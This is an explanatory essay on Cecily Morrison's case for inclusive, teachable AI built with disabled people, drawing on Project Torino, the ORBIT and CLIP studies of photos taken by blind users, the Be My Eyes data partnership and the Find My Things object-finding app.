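# Cecily Morrison's argument that responsible AI must be designed with disabled people

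## What Morrison argues and where the argument comes from

Cecily Morrison studies human-computer interaction, or how people use computers, at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. She argues that companies fail many disabled people when they build artificial intelligence (AI) for a majority that is easy to serve and plan to adapt it for everyone else later. She wants disabled people to help shape the models, the data and the tests from the start. Her argument is part of responsible AI, the practice of building and testing AI so that it is fair, safe and accountable to the people it affects.

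According to her Microsoft Research profile, Morrison has a degree in ethnomusicology and a doctorate in computer science, and co-leads a team called Teachable AI Experience. Her elder son is blind. In a podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2019), she said she doubted she would have innovated in the same way without the experience of having a blind child.

### Disability as a mismatch

Morrison starts from the mismatch view, in which disability arises from a poor fit between a person and an environment, so changing the environment can reduce it. Her example is the dropped kerb. A high kerb stops both a wheelchair user and a parent with a pushchair, and lowering it lets both cross. The older "medical model" treats a disabled person as ill and in need of repair, while the "social model", which her colleague Meredith Ringel Morris described on another Microsoft Research podcast, puts much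 of the blame on how society treats people.

Technology is part of the environment too, so on this view the people who design it can create disability without meaning to. Inclusive design is a method for avoiding that, and Morrison takes its three steps from a Microsoft handbook. Designers first identify whom a product excludes. They then work with people who experience the world differently. Morrison argues that this is necessary because designers tend to design for themselves without noticing, so a team of similar people keeps producing small variations on one idea. Finally, designers extend the result to many people. A phone that works with one hand suits someone with one arm, someone with a broken arm, and someone holding a baby. Morrison offers this as a reply to the common complaint that there are few disabled users.

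### Project Torino

Morrison's fullest test of the method was Project Torino, a programming language made of physical parts for children aged seven to eleven. The project was unplanned. It grew out of a workshop where she and her colleagues had blind and low-vision children invent gadgets (one girl designed a hat that kept the light at the level she needed to see). Afterwards, the parents asked how their children could learn to code, and Morrison had no answer. Children of that age usually learn by dragging coloured blocks around a screen, and when the team tried adding assistive technology to existing languages, a child ended up in tears.

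In *Torino*, Morrison, Villar and colleagues describe four workshops they held over three months with four children, aged eight to twelve, who had different levels of sight. In the first workshop, one boy used a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a screen. He changed numbers in a short program without realising that the lines were inside a loop, and grew agitated when the results made no sense. He understood the program only after his mother had copied it out in braille. He could hear every line, but the screen reader didn't convey the program's overall structure, which a sighted child can see at a glance from the indentation.

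The team next tried copying the on-screen blocks as physical blocks, which also failed. Blind children knocked over magnetic constructions while feeling their shape, and the children lined square blocks up in a row and then mostly left them alone. They much preferred a stretchy rubber monkey that one of them had brought. So the researchers tried rounded "beads" joined by wires with headphone plugs, which click into place and stay there. When given wired pieces, both pairs of children plugged one back into itself and guessed that it would repeat, before anyone had explained loops to them.

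In the finished design, each bead is one command, such as play, pause or loop, and the program produces music or a story. A child can follow the wire by hand while the program runs. The beads are coloured because children with some sight had trouble finding white ones on the table.

Ten children of mixed visual ability then tested a single prototype, in an evaluation that used no quantitative measures. By the end, all of them could trace a simple sequence. Two sighted boys spent much of their time laying the beads out and discussing the order before plugging anything in. The direction of the loop confused blind children, and sighted partners often had to wait because reading by touch takes longer.

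A larger British trial followed, and the team's slides in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Physical programming inclusive of young children with visual disabilities* (2021) give its results. Seventy-five children and 30 teachers completed it, and the children's median rating of their own coding ability rose from two stars to four out of five. This compares pupils before and after they received new equipment and a new course, so it can't show that the beads teach better than another method would. In January 2019 Microsoft announced that it would transfer the technology to the American Printing House for the Blind, a nonprofit that planned to distribute it as Code Jumper.

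Torino is good evidence for designing with the people a product excludes. Physical blocks were a sensible idea and experienced designers believed in them, but four children showed that they were wrong. The evidence for "extend to many" is weaker. Morrison told Microsoft (2017) that she wanted something a whole mainstream class could use together, but the team planned to recruit for the large trial at a conference for teachers of visually impaired children. Sighted children did take to the beads in the small study. The remaining evidence is mostly a prediction in Microsoft's *With Code Jumper, experts look to jumpstart computer science interest for kids*. Craig Meador, the printing house's president, who was about to distribute the product, expects every pupil in a classroom to want a turn.

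### The argument about AI

Morrison carried the same thinking over to AI, and she puts it most directly in an interview for Forward Future's *A Day in the Life of a Researcher at Microsoft* (2025). Set out as premises and a conclusion, with some help from her other statements, it runs like this:

1. Disabled people's needs vary a great deal, even among people with the same disability.
2. No developer can foresee all of those needs.
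3. Developers who solve "the easy 80%" first and postpone the rest leave many people badly served.
4. So developers should make models extensible from the start, meaning that people can adapt them to needs nobody planned for, and disabled people should help decide how.

The claim about variety is the easiest to accept. In an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Morrison points out that two people with the same disability label may have different needs. Torino supports this. Of roughly 25,000 visually disabled children in the UK, fewer than 1,000 learn exclusively by touch, and many children registered as blind rely on colour to get around. A team that assumed blind children learn only by touch would have misjudged what most of them needed. The claim about foresight follows fairly naturally, and Morrison states it flatly: "No AI developer or company can fathom what the entire world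 needs."

The "easy 80%" premise is more open to dispute, since the other 20% could be served in a second round. Morrison replies in part that waiting does damage even when the second round comes. Teachers told the Torino team that blind children who had to wait for an accessible text-based language fell so far behind their classmates in understanding that catching up was almost impossible. She also thinks early choices become hard to reverse, and in Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* she warns that backtracking in five years "won't be possible". That seems too strong, given how often companies retrain and replace their models. But habits of data collection and standard tests probably last longer than any one model, and developers can easily keep missing a need that no test covers. Finding out how badly current models serve disabled people requires measurement,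 including tests on photographs taken by blind users.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. Varied and unforeseeable needs are a reason to build adaptable models, but a company could do that and still keep every important decision to itself. To argue for shared decisions, Morrison needs a further premise about who has the knowledge or the right to decide. She supplies it in the same Microsoft article: "what is right is not something that Microsoft should decide". She also made the point at the European Accessibility Summit. According to the European Disability Forum's *European Accessibility summit*, her talk covered the diversity within marginalised communities and the need to let users personalise their experience, and she summed it up as "no AI about us without us".

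Morrison's argument has changed since 2019. In the podcast from that year, disabled people inspire designers and work alongside them, and the designers then produce a finished product. By 2025 she wants people to keep shaping the system themselves, by teaching a model with their own examples or, as communities, by defining what a good image of them looks like. She also gives far more weight to evaluation, telling Forward Future that nobody can choose the right training data without first defining the outcome they want. In 2019 she was already looking for ways to personalise AI without taking a lot of data from people or expecting them to understand computer science.

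Morrison does not use the phrase "edge cases" in the podcast or the 2025 interview, though other people often describe her position as a concern for them. The phrase fits her view badly because it implies that the majority's product is the standard and everyone else is an exception to it.

### Treviranus and the human starburst

Jutta Treviranus, of OCAD University in Canada, independently reached a similar position. In *We Count*, a talk for a workshop on the web and machine learning, Treviranus asks the audience to imagine everyone's needs as points on a chart with many dimensions. About 80% of the points crowd into the middle fifth of the space, close enough together that one design or statistical prediction suits most of them. The remaining 20% scatter across the rest, far from the centre and from each other, so the chart looks like a starburst.

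Because the outer points are so far apart, adding "disabled people" to a dataset as one more group may not help much. In 2015 Treviranus tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections with the case of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards. Every model directed the vehicle to drive on, which would have run her over. The developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more data about wheelchair users. When she did, the models produced the same result with greater confidence, because the new data showed wheelchairs moving forwards.

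Treviranus offers a single anecdote about models more than a decade old and gives no figures. Still, it is plausible that more examples of typical wheelchair users can strengthen a model's wrong prediction about an atypical one. Maitreya Shah, a blind lawyer and researcher, describes a related paradox in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*. An algorithm built without disability data may discriminate, but sorting the data by identity category still misses people who don't fit the categories.

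Treviranus and Morrison propose different remedies. Treviranus wants to change how models learn, and describes an early experiment, the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts the top off the bell curve so that a model has to attend to the edges. Morrison places more hope in letting people extend a model themselves, which gives users some of the work that Treviranus's approach leaves mostly to developers.

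### If only a few people benefit

Both of them also say that designing for people at the margins benefits everyone, which leaves their case open to an objection. The wider benefit is no reason to build a feature that helps forty people and no one else. Way (2026), in *The Accommodation Was Always Possible*, gives a real example of the danger. Disabled workers asked for remote work for decades, but employers granted it only when everyone needed it.

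The mismatch view gives Morrison a decent answer. If designers cause the exclusion, they have a reason to fix it whether or not anyone else gains, and the wider benefit becomes a way to persuade whoever controls the budget. In her 2025 interview she relies more on this argument, talking about people underserved by technology and an "AI divide" that could split countries into richer and poorer groups.

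Morrison offers less guidance when one group's needs conflict with another's. The Torino team decided against braille labels because it wanted nothing that only blind children would use, and little was lost because the beads have shapes that children can feel. The conflict is harder to resolve on a video call, where a blind participant may want visual privacy while a deaf participant wants visual cues. "Extend to many" includes no rule for choosing between them or for deciding who pays. A Torino system needs 45 circuit boards and 105 plastic parts, and in its slides in the Raspberry Pi Foundation material, the team asks how schools can get hold of something that costs more than software.

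### Is access enough?

*Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical criticism. "Crip" is a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed, and "cripping" AI means rebuilding it around disabled people's experience instead of making existing systems accessible. The paper calls on researchers to expose and dismantle ableist assumptions, which treat a non-disabled body or mind as the proper standard. It also calls for disabled people's own knowledge to count as expertise, and for recognition of the work they do to create access.

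Morrison can partly agree with them about assumptions, since she too denies that disability is simply a fault in a person. But a designer can remove a mismatch without changing the standard that produced it. For example, automatic captions can delete a speaker's stutter. The software can then handle the person's speech, so in one sense the fit has improved. Yet Tang and colleagues report that many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep it, because they regard stuttering as a legitimate way to speak. The mismatch view doesn't specify whether the standard should come from the person or the technology.

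Torino is a good example of why disabled people's knowledge matters in design, because what the children knew about touch overturned the adults' design. *Cripping AI* shows how much this knowledge can matter. When people who stutter checked a widely used dataset of stuttered speech, they disagreed with the labels on more than a quarter of the clips. But the Torino researchers still set the learning goals themselves, from the school curriculum. Morrison's later work on community image libraries goes further because the communities decide what counts as good.

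The criticism about labour is the most awkward for Morrison. Personalised systems typically ask users for recordings or images, and critics warn that relying too heavily on these systems shifts responsibility onto disabled people and distracts from more basic repairs. Morrison's aim of personalising without much data or technical knowledge would reduce this work, but in the 2025 interview she doesn't discuss who should pay for it or maintain it. Some such work is welcome. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher who can't type without pain, told the Harvard Gazette that she writes code through a heavily customised speech system and would have no career without speech-to-text AI. She wants such tools to be easier for everyone to customise. The complaint is strongest where disabled people must do extra work to get a service that others receive ready-made.

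*Cripping AI* presents a framework drawn from its authors' own research but no trial showing that systems built this way work better. It does ask, as Shah does, whether disabled people want a given technology at all. For Torino, the answer is clearly yes, because families asked for it. Assess MS, an earlier Microsoft project that used cameras to track multiple sclerosis, began when the drug company Novartis asked for a "neurologist in a box". Morrison's team persuaded Novartis to accept a different product, but none of the three steps of inclusive design would have let patients turn the project down.

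## How vision models fail on pictures taken by blind people

To check Morrison's claim that general models serve disabled people badly, researchers can test the models on pictures taken by blind people. A blind photographer can't see on the screen whether the object is in the frame or the room is too dark, and may own things that seldom appear in pictures on the web. Test pictures of this kind used to be scarce. In Microsoft's *Shrinking the ‘data desert’*, Mary Bellard, who oversaw the company's AI for Accessibility programme, compared the field to a packed car with no petrol.

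### ORBIT

Microsoft funded several datasets in response, including ORBIT, which Morrison worked on. It contains 3,822 videos of 486 objects that 77 blind and low-vision people filmed on their own phones (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021).

The contributors filmed their own belongings, such as remote controls, keys, wallets, guide canes and Braille readers, and submitted the videos anonymously through an accessible iPhone app. The researchers asked for video because a moving camera is more likely to capture the object at some point, and filming takes less effort than repeatedly trying to take one good photo. Contributors filmed each object on its own and then among other objects, which produced 2,996 "clean" videos and 826 "cluttered" ones.

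miniImageNet, a standard dataset for this kind of research, has exactly 600 pictures of every category. ORBIT has between 3 and 46 videos of each object, and they include blur, odd angles and objects half out of the frame, which the standard datasets lack. ORBIT is still tidier than real life, because the team left out some of the 97 people who contributed to the full collection, such as those who hadn't supplied both kinds of video.

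The first benchmark tested few-shot learning, in which a model adapts to a new category from a few examples. The team trained four methods on videos from 44 users and tested them on 17 others. Each model learned a test user's objects from that person's clean videos, then had to name the object in every frame of new videos. The four methods were right in 65% to 71% of frames in clean videos, but only 50% to 54% in cluttered ones, where a perfect model would have reached about 95%. For some users, one method scored as low as 25%.

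When the researchers trained the same methods on Meta-Dataset, a large standard collection, accuracy on clean videos fell to between 43% and 61%. The drop supports collecting data from blind people, although the ORBIT training videos also followed the same filming instructions as the test videos.

### How CLIP recognises an object

The ORBIT models were small. The next question was whether a model trained on a vast number of web images would have the same trouble. CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images to text, was a sensible one to test because developers had built it into so many other systems. It can classify pictures "zero-shot", meaning without any examples of the task, in four steps:

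1. CLIP's text encoder turns each possible label, such as "keys" or "guide cane", into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar things close together.
2. Its image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding of the same length.
3. The program measures how closely the photograph's embedding *u* points in the same direction as each label's embedding *v*, using the cosine similarity *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|).
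4. The label with the highest similarity becomes the answer.

The "zero" in "zero-shot" means that CLIP gets no examples for the task at hand, though its original training may well have included thousands of pictures of keys. In this set-up, CLIP also always outputs a label from the list, even if none fits well.

### What 25 versions of CLIP got wrong

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), again including Morrison, tested 25 versions of CLIP in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. The versions differed in size and in training data, which ranged from 80 million to 3.8 billion pairs of images and text. The blind users' pictures came from ORBIT and from VizWiz-Classification, a set of 8,900 photographs that people took with a question-answering app. The researchers compared these with two collections from the web, MS-COCO and Open Images, keeping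 the number of labels per task and pictures per label the same.

On average, CLIP was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on the blind users' pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst. But the collections also contain different objects with different labels, so the photography can't explain the whole gap. The team's other experiments are more informative because they separate the possible causes.

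The first was the objects themselves. The researchers sorted ORBIT's objects into 55 that assist blind people and 431 that anyone might use. They then had CLIP label pictures from each group by choosing between the correct label and 19 wrong ones that named ordinary objects. In another test, they first showed CLIP five examples of each object.

| Accuracy in Massiceti and colleagues' test | Clean, no examples | Clean, five examples | Cluttered, no examples | Cluttered, five examples |
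|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 86.2% | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 88.3% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 17.1 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 14.6 |

Braille note-takers, talking-book devices and liquid level indicators, which warn a blind person that a cup is nearly full, were among the worst recognized. Versions trained on more data did better on everything, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Five examples nearly closed the gap for clean pictures, but in cluttered ones a gap of 14 to 15 points remained even with 40. The method worked well only for versions already trained on very large datasets.

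Poor picture quality also reduced accuracy. Using a regression to hold other factors constant, the team estimated that poor lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points on ORBIT and 8 on VizWiz. The respective drops were 11 and 1 points for blur, 9 and 8 for an awkward angle, and 9 and 14 for an obstructed view. Bad framing appeared to raise accuracy on ORBIT, but only because contributors started filming close to the object and then moved away.

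These flaws in the pictures generally hurt recognition of disability objects no more than recognition of ordinary ones. That fits the idea that disabled users expose general weaknesses in the models, since a sighted person's dark photo of a mug would presumably be harder to recognize too. Most sighted people, however, would never run into CLIP's difficulty with guide canes.

The third cause was the wording of labels. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when a label gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave the material ("plastic cup"). Speaking on a Microsoft Research panel, Massiceti said the team only knew to test this because its members had spent a combined 20 years or more working with blind people, who often describe things by material. This is good evidence for Morrison's view of who should help design tests, because a team without that experience could have collected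 thousands of blind users' photos and still missed the fault.

### Why more web data didn't help

Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three web datasets, LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, to find out why the gap remained despite extra training data. They reported that disability objects appear 16 to 17 times less often than other objects, and materials about four times less often than colours.

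The first ratio depends heavily on the counting method. The team searched for about 15 names for each type of disability object but only two for each ordinary type, then divided the mentions by the number of names, so rare synonyms lower the disability average. Dividing by types of object instead would give a ratio of roughly two for LAION-400M. That is too low, because searching for more names would also find more mentions of ordinary objects. Disability objects are scarce in the captions (18,326 mentions among 384 million phrases), but "17 times" is not a reliable measure of the gap.

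### How the fault spreads

Other developers reuse CLIP, so its weaknesses can turn up in their systems. OWL-ViT, a CLIP-based model that draws boxes around objects in a picture, consistently found six of ten ordinary objects in a small test but only three of ten disability objects. Even when it boxed a disability object correctly, its confidence was about a fifth of what it was for ordinary objects, so an app that hides uncertain results could leave the object out. DALL-E 2, an image generator that also relies on CLIP, had similar trouble drawing disability objects.

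Dataset builders also use CLIP to filter images and captions collected from the web, discarding pairs with low similarity scores. This removes many captions unrelated to their images. But if CLIP doesn't recognise a liquid level indicator, an accurate caption for one may also score low and be discarded, leaving even fewer examples for training the next model.

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of this kind of filtering, found that it was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions, and that it made some existing shortages worse. Given CLIP's test results, it is reasonable to infer that disability data is affected in the same way. Developers might not notice, because they often judge a filter by the resulting model's score on popular benchmarks, which don't include guide canes or Braille displays.

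CLIP can do similar damage when researchers use it to grade a model's captions by their similarity to the image, as they often do. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) used a version of this score on blind people's photographs in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. In the CLIP study, adding an object's material to its name lowered the average score from 24.07 to 23.88, while adding its colour raised it to 25.20. A developer who tuned a captioning model to this score could therefore discourage it from naming materials, which many blind users want in a description.

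### Which gaps have closed

CLIP and ORBIT's first models are too old to represent what AI can do now. The clearest newer test is in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,859 photographs that blind people took of household products. The researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand instead of using automatic scores, partly because poor images can distort those scores. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

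GPT-4.1, the best of the four models, identified 98.5% of products in good photographs but 74.9% in flawed ones. Its accuracy was 63.6% when blur, bad framing and rotation occurred together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly behind, at 95.7% and 71.7%. The researchers kept only photos in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching online, so the photos usually contained enough information to identify it.

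So the gap has more or less closed for clear pictures of ordinary packaged products, but in 2025 it was still large for flawed pictures. Some mistakes are dangerous. One of the 86 blind and low-vision people Garg and colleagues surveyed described an app that identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. The test doesn't cover the much stronger models released since GPT-4.1, which would probably do better.

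There is less evidence about disability objects. Karamolegkou and colleagues listed them among the weaknesses of the 12 open models they tested, and gave the example of a liquid level indicator that a model called a measuring cup. Language was another weakness. The model that answered blind users' questions best in English had 75.6% accuracy there, but only 16.9% across other languages.

Video remains harder than still images. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models mainly on first-person footage from blind people and found that the models struggled most when they had to warn of a hazard without being asked. In *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 12 small open models correctly answered 54% of blind users' questions about their videos. We can't infer much from either result about the strongest models of late 2026.

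An accurate answer can also be unhelpful. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, an image-description service for blind people. In the study, the service often gave long answers instead of the detail the person needed.

### The Be My Eyes partnership

Be My AI belongs to Be My Eyes, a company that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call. Recordings of those calls show what blind people need help with, on a far larger scale than ORBIT. In October 2024, Be My Eyes (2024) announced that it would supply videos to Microsoft for training AI. Microsoft justified the deal partly with the CLIP study. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) reports that recognition of disability objects is about 30% less accurate, which matches the 17-point gap on clean pictures if the 30% is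 a relative fall.

Be My Eyes (2024) had announced the terms that July in its new data policy. The company shares videos unless a user opts out by email. Opting out covers past and future recordings and does not affect access to the service. The company removes personal information from the videos' metadata. Partners may not use the videos for marketing and must delete them after training. The policy excludes photos sent to Be My AI, except in tests for which users sign a separate agreement. The blind members of the company's board have the final say and can veto data decisions, which gives blind people some of the authority that Morrison argues for.

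Neither company's announcement includes evidence that the videos improved a model. Li and colleagues suggest that footage alone may not help much. Training three models on blind people's videos with the original reference answers raised accuracy by only one to two points. When the team rewrote the answers to follow blind users' known preferences, such as giving directions relative to the person, the gain over the untrained models was four to nine points. The test used answers rewritten in the same way, which favours the second approach. Still, who decides what counts as a good answer seems to matter, as well as who films the videos.

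### Privacy

Collecting more disability data also means recording more of disabled people's private lives. A video call about a prescription may show the person's name, medicine and kitchen, and removing metadata leaves all of these in the picture. *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023) points out that blind people can't inspect their own photographs for private details, so they have to rely on whoever holds the data. That makes an opt-out system a weak form of consent. Someone who never saw the announcement contributes by default, and a visitor who walks through the shot has no practical way to refuse.

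According to Double Tap's *Balancing Kindness and Privacy*, a few volunteers have already misused their calls with blind users by recording them and posting them on TikTok, though this didn't involve AI training. Be My Eyes responded with takedowns, monitoring and volunteer education. Avoiding AI therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, and the people in Garg and colleagues' survey saw risks in both AI and human help. More than half would mostly use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, often to avoid embarrassment in front of a stranger. When the concern was data privacy, 46.5% would mostly turn to a person.

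These risks are a reason to collect data more carefully, as ORBIT did. Its contributors knew they were filming for research and chose what to show. Collecting data this way limits the size of the dataset, and 77 people can't represent every home, object and language. Running an open model on one's own computer would also keep pictures private, but the two open models that Garg and colleagues tested recognised only 44.1% and 36.1% of products in flawed photographs. In 2025, people who wanted that privacy had to accept much worse descriptions, though newer open models may have narrowed the difference.

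## Models that users teach themselves

Even a very large dataset will not contain one particular person's keys. Morrison's answer is Teachable AI, which users personalise by giving it their own examples or constraints. She explained on a Microsoft Research podcast in December 2023 that needs varied so much, even among blind people, that her team decided to build for individuals and let each of them shape the system.

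The idea predates her project. Hernisa Kacorri, a computer scientist now at the University of Maryland, proposed teachable machines for accessibility in 2017.

Companies often personalise their products by guessing what people want from their behaviour. Morrison's example is a shopping site that keeps offering nappies to someone who bought some for a friend. The shopper didn't ask for this and may have no way to correct it. In a teachable system, the user picks the examples it learns from and can replace them. Morrison argues in Microsoft's *Find My Things* that this "removes Microsoft as the arbitrator" of who AI is for. The company still decides what people can teach and how.

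Find My Things, a phone tool that helps blind people locate their belongings, is the team's main test of the idea. It grew out of PeopleLens, a headset that described nearby people to blind children. Daniela Massiceti, who led the machine learning, told Microsoft Research that each user wanted something different from those descriptions. Personalising descriptions of a busy social scene was too hard, so the team chose the simplest case it could find, which was objects.

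### Learning an object from a few examples

A typical deep learning model needs hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures to learn a new category, while few-shot learning needs perhaps five or ten. Prototypical Networks, one of the simplest few-shot methods, uses a neural network to turn each example picture into an embedding, then averages the embeddings for each object to get that object's "prototype". It gives a new picture the label of the nearest prototype.

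Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers, and that a user had taught the program two objects with two pictures each:

- The keys are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), so their prototype is (0.9, 0.1).
- The cane is at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7), so its prototype is (0.2, 0.8).
- A new frame arrives at (0.7, 0.3). Its distance from the keys is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, and its distance from the cane is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The program labels it "keys".

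Teaching a third object only means calculating another average. The network itself stays the same, which makes the method fast.

*Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, 2023) confirms that Find My Things uses Prototypical Networks. Each prototype averages 80 frames, and the embeddings are much longer. The team also added confidence thresholds. Without them, the program would have to label an empty carpet as keys or a cane.

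The network learned to produce useful embeddings from the ORBIT videos. The researchers also tried fine-tuning it on each user's objects, but this took 36 seconds instead of two on a powerful graphics processor and was a point less accurate. Replacing the network with a version of CLIP raised accuracy on ORBIT from 69.8% to 74.8%, but CLIP was much slower on a phone. Massiceti recalled that some of the largest models drained the battery within a couple of minutes. The team chose the smaller network despite its lower accuracy.

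### From four videos to a set of keys

Teaching and finding work like this:

1. The user puts the object on a clear surface, touches it with the phone and taps the screen. The app marks that point in space with the phone's augmented-reality software.
2. The user slowly draws the phone back towards their shoulder. The app saves a frame every 2 mm until it has 200, which takes about 40 cm of movement.
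3. The user films another side of the object, then films it on a chair and on the floor, making four videos in all.
4. The app selects 20 frames from each video and averages their embeddings on the phone. This takes about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro and eight on an iPhone 8.
5. To find the object later, the user chooses it from a list and sweeps the phone around the room. The app divides each camera frame into boxes of different sizes, compares them with the prototype and keeps subdividing the most promising ones. It can locate objects up to four metres away, but not if they are under the sofa.
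6. When a box passes the higher confidence threshold, the app calculates the object's position in the room and begins to guide the user. The beeps get faster and higher as the phone approaches, and there are vibrations and visual cues as well.

### Which examples work best

Morrison said on the podcast that her team had expected more data and better pictures to improve recognition. The researchers tested this on 158 objects from ORBIT. Accuracy averaged 90.5% when all the teaching frames were perfect, rose to 96.0% when a fifth of them were both blurred and badly framed, and peaked at 97.0% when four-fifths were.

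This is probably because people move the phone as they search, so the frames the app has to recognise are also blurred and off-centre. Most of the improvement came from the first fifth, though, so the result is mainly evidence against teaching with only perfect pictures.

Adding frames didn't help either. Accuracy was highest with 10 to 20 frames from each video, and sampling more reduced it by three or four points. The researchers suspected that extra frames added noise. In the example above, a poor picture of the keys at (0.5, 0.5) would shift their prototype from (0.9, 0.1) to about (0.77, 0.23), which is closer to the cane's. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the other experiment, where frames that were all flawed still gave 96.8% accuracy. Whatever the cause, the app could ask users for much less.

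### What the citizen designers changed

These experiments couldn't show what a blind person would find easy to film. To find out, the team recruited eight blind and low-vision people aged 14 to 25 through VICTA, a British charity. Three read braille and five read print. Morrison calls them "citizen designers" because they did more than test a finished product. Over four months they attended three day-long workshops, where they learned design methods, built prototypes and compared alternatives alongside the researchers.

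One of them was Karolina Pakėnaitė, a deaf-blind doctoral student at the University of Bath who has tunnel vision. Morrison noticed Pakėnaitė filming her object from very far away and asked why. Pakėnaitė said that if she wanted the app to work from far away, she should teach it from far away. Her theory was sensible and close to what the team's own experiments suggested about matching the conditions of use. It was wrong because the app crops and processes the frames in ways she couldn't have known about, and a distant object leaves too few pixels to learn from.

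The team designed the procedure so that users wouldn't need to understand all this, instead of explaining it to them. That is why everyone now starts with the phone touching the object and pulls it back. The team also set the limit of four videos because several people had tried to improve recognition by adding examples and made it worse.

An early version of the app kept announcing that the object was in frame, because an object missing from the picture was the only fault that seriously damaged teaching. The designers found the announcements stressful and rejected them. One asked why they couldn't just assume they were doing well unless they heard otherwise. The app now gives feedback only when the object leaves the frame.

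Pakėnaitė's experience also led to the vibration cues. She couldn't hear the spoken messages unless she lifted the phone to her ear, and then the camera no longer pointed at the object. Other people can use the vibrations on a quiet train. In the last yard of a search, people tended to step past a dropped object and then feel around on the floor in front of them, so the app now changes its sounds at that distance and gives an instruction to move down.

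A sighted team probably wouldn't have found all of these improvements alone. But the group was narrow. Its members were young, confident with phones and already interested in design, so we can't learn much from them about a 75-year-old who has recently lost her sight. The work also left users with fewer choices about how to teach the model. Morrison and her colleagues defend this by arguing that in accessibility, developers should do most of the experimenting.

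### The 2023 evaluation

Fifteen blind and low-vision people, including three of the citizen designers, then tried the app without a researcher present. Most of the others came through a back-to-work programme run by the Canadian National Institute for the Blind. After a half-hour briefing call, the participants spent about an hour teaching the app three objects and searching for each one twice. They then taught it two more and used it as they liked for a week.

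Participants used the app 116 times. The researchers excluded 30 of these uses because of technical errors, such as the augmented-reality software failing to start properly. In 71 of the remaining 86, or 83%, participants found the object and reported that the app had helped at least somewhat. But someone looking for their keys probably doesn't care which part of the software failed, and the app succeeded in only 61% of all 116 uses.

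In the recordings, the app located an object correctly 72.4% of the time when it was in view and within four metres. It had trouble with poor lighting, glare and objects the same colour as the surface, such as a white earbud on a white tile. In 13 of the valid searches, phones without a laser depth sensor failed to guide the user to the right place.

The best evidence for letting users teach the model is the list of objects they chose. Fifteen people added 58 objects of 37 kinds, and 25 of those kinds appeared only once. Keys were the most common, but the list also included pliers, dryer balls, a braille stylus and two guide dogs. A developer trying to guess what people wanted to find would surely have missed some of these.

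Twelve of the 15 participants said they felt more confident about finding their things with the app, and nine thought it would help them search discreetly in public. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the app is faster than searching by hand or calling a sighted volunteer. Most of the searches were probably set tasks, which would account for 90 searches if everyone completed them.

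Microsoft released Find My Things to the public in 2024 as part of Seeing AI, its free app that describes the user's surroundings. In its announcement, Microsoft gave no figures for how many people use it.

### Do better general models make teaching unnecessary?

The release notes in Microsoft's *Seeing AI* show that the same update let users ask questions about any photo, with no teaching. General assistants have improved a lot since then. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world*, describe ScribeMe, an app with thousands of users in 140 countries. A blind 16-year-old used it through smart glasses on a safari in Kenya and, without anyone having to film the animals first, heard a running commentary on them, how far away they were and what they were doing.

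This is a serious objection to Find My Things in particular. A strong general model can probably recognise most of the 37 kinds of object that people taught Find My Things. The app was also designed mainly to tell different kinds of object apart. The team encouraged users to teach it keys and a wallet, for instance, but not a red marker and a green one, because early models confused similar objects with very high confidence. But an earlier study by Kacorri and colleagues found that blind people particularly liked the idea of distinguishing objects that feel alike, such as bottles of shampoo. A general model can often tell such objects apart by reading their labels.

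Teaching is harder to replace when a user needs to identify which object is theirs. A participant in *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) imagined looking for her own cane at a conference of 5,000 blind people. However good the model, general knowledge about canes wouldn't help, and somebody would have to supply information about hers.

In *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026) tested this with everyday objects such as bottles, cups and pliers. In one task, a model had to decide whether "my bottle" appeared in a video. Where possible, the wrong answers were other bottles, so knowing the category wasn't enough. In the other task, the object was always present and the model had to draw a box around it. The researchers gave the models no reference pictures, one picture, or all the available pictures.

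| Accuracy in Xue and colleagues' test | No picture | One picture | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognising the object | 51.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, recognising the object | 49.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, locating the object | 72.5% | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, locating the object | 64.5% | 85.5% | 82.6% |

Without a picture, the models could only guess whether the object was the user's, and random guessing would have scored 50%. One picture made a large difference. Extra pictures added little, but most objects came with only one or two, so this is a weak test of whether more would help.

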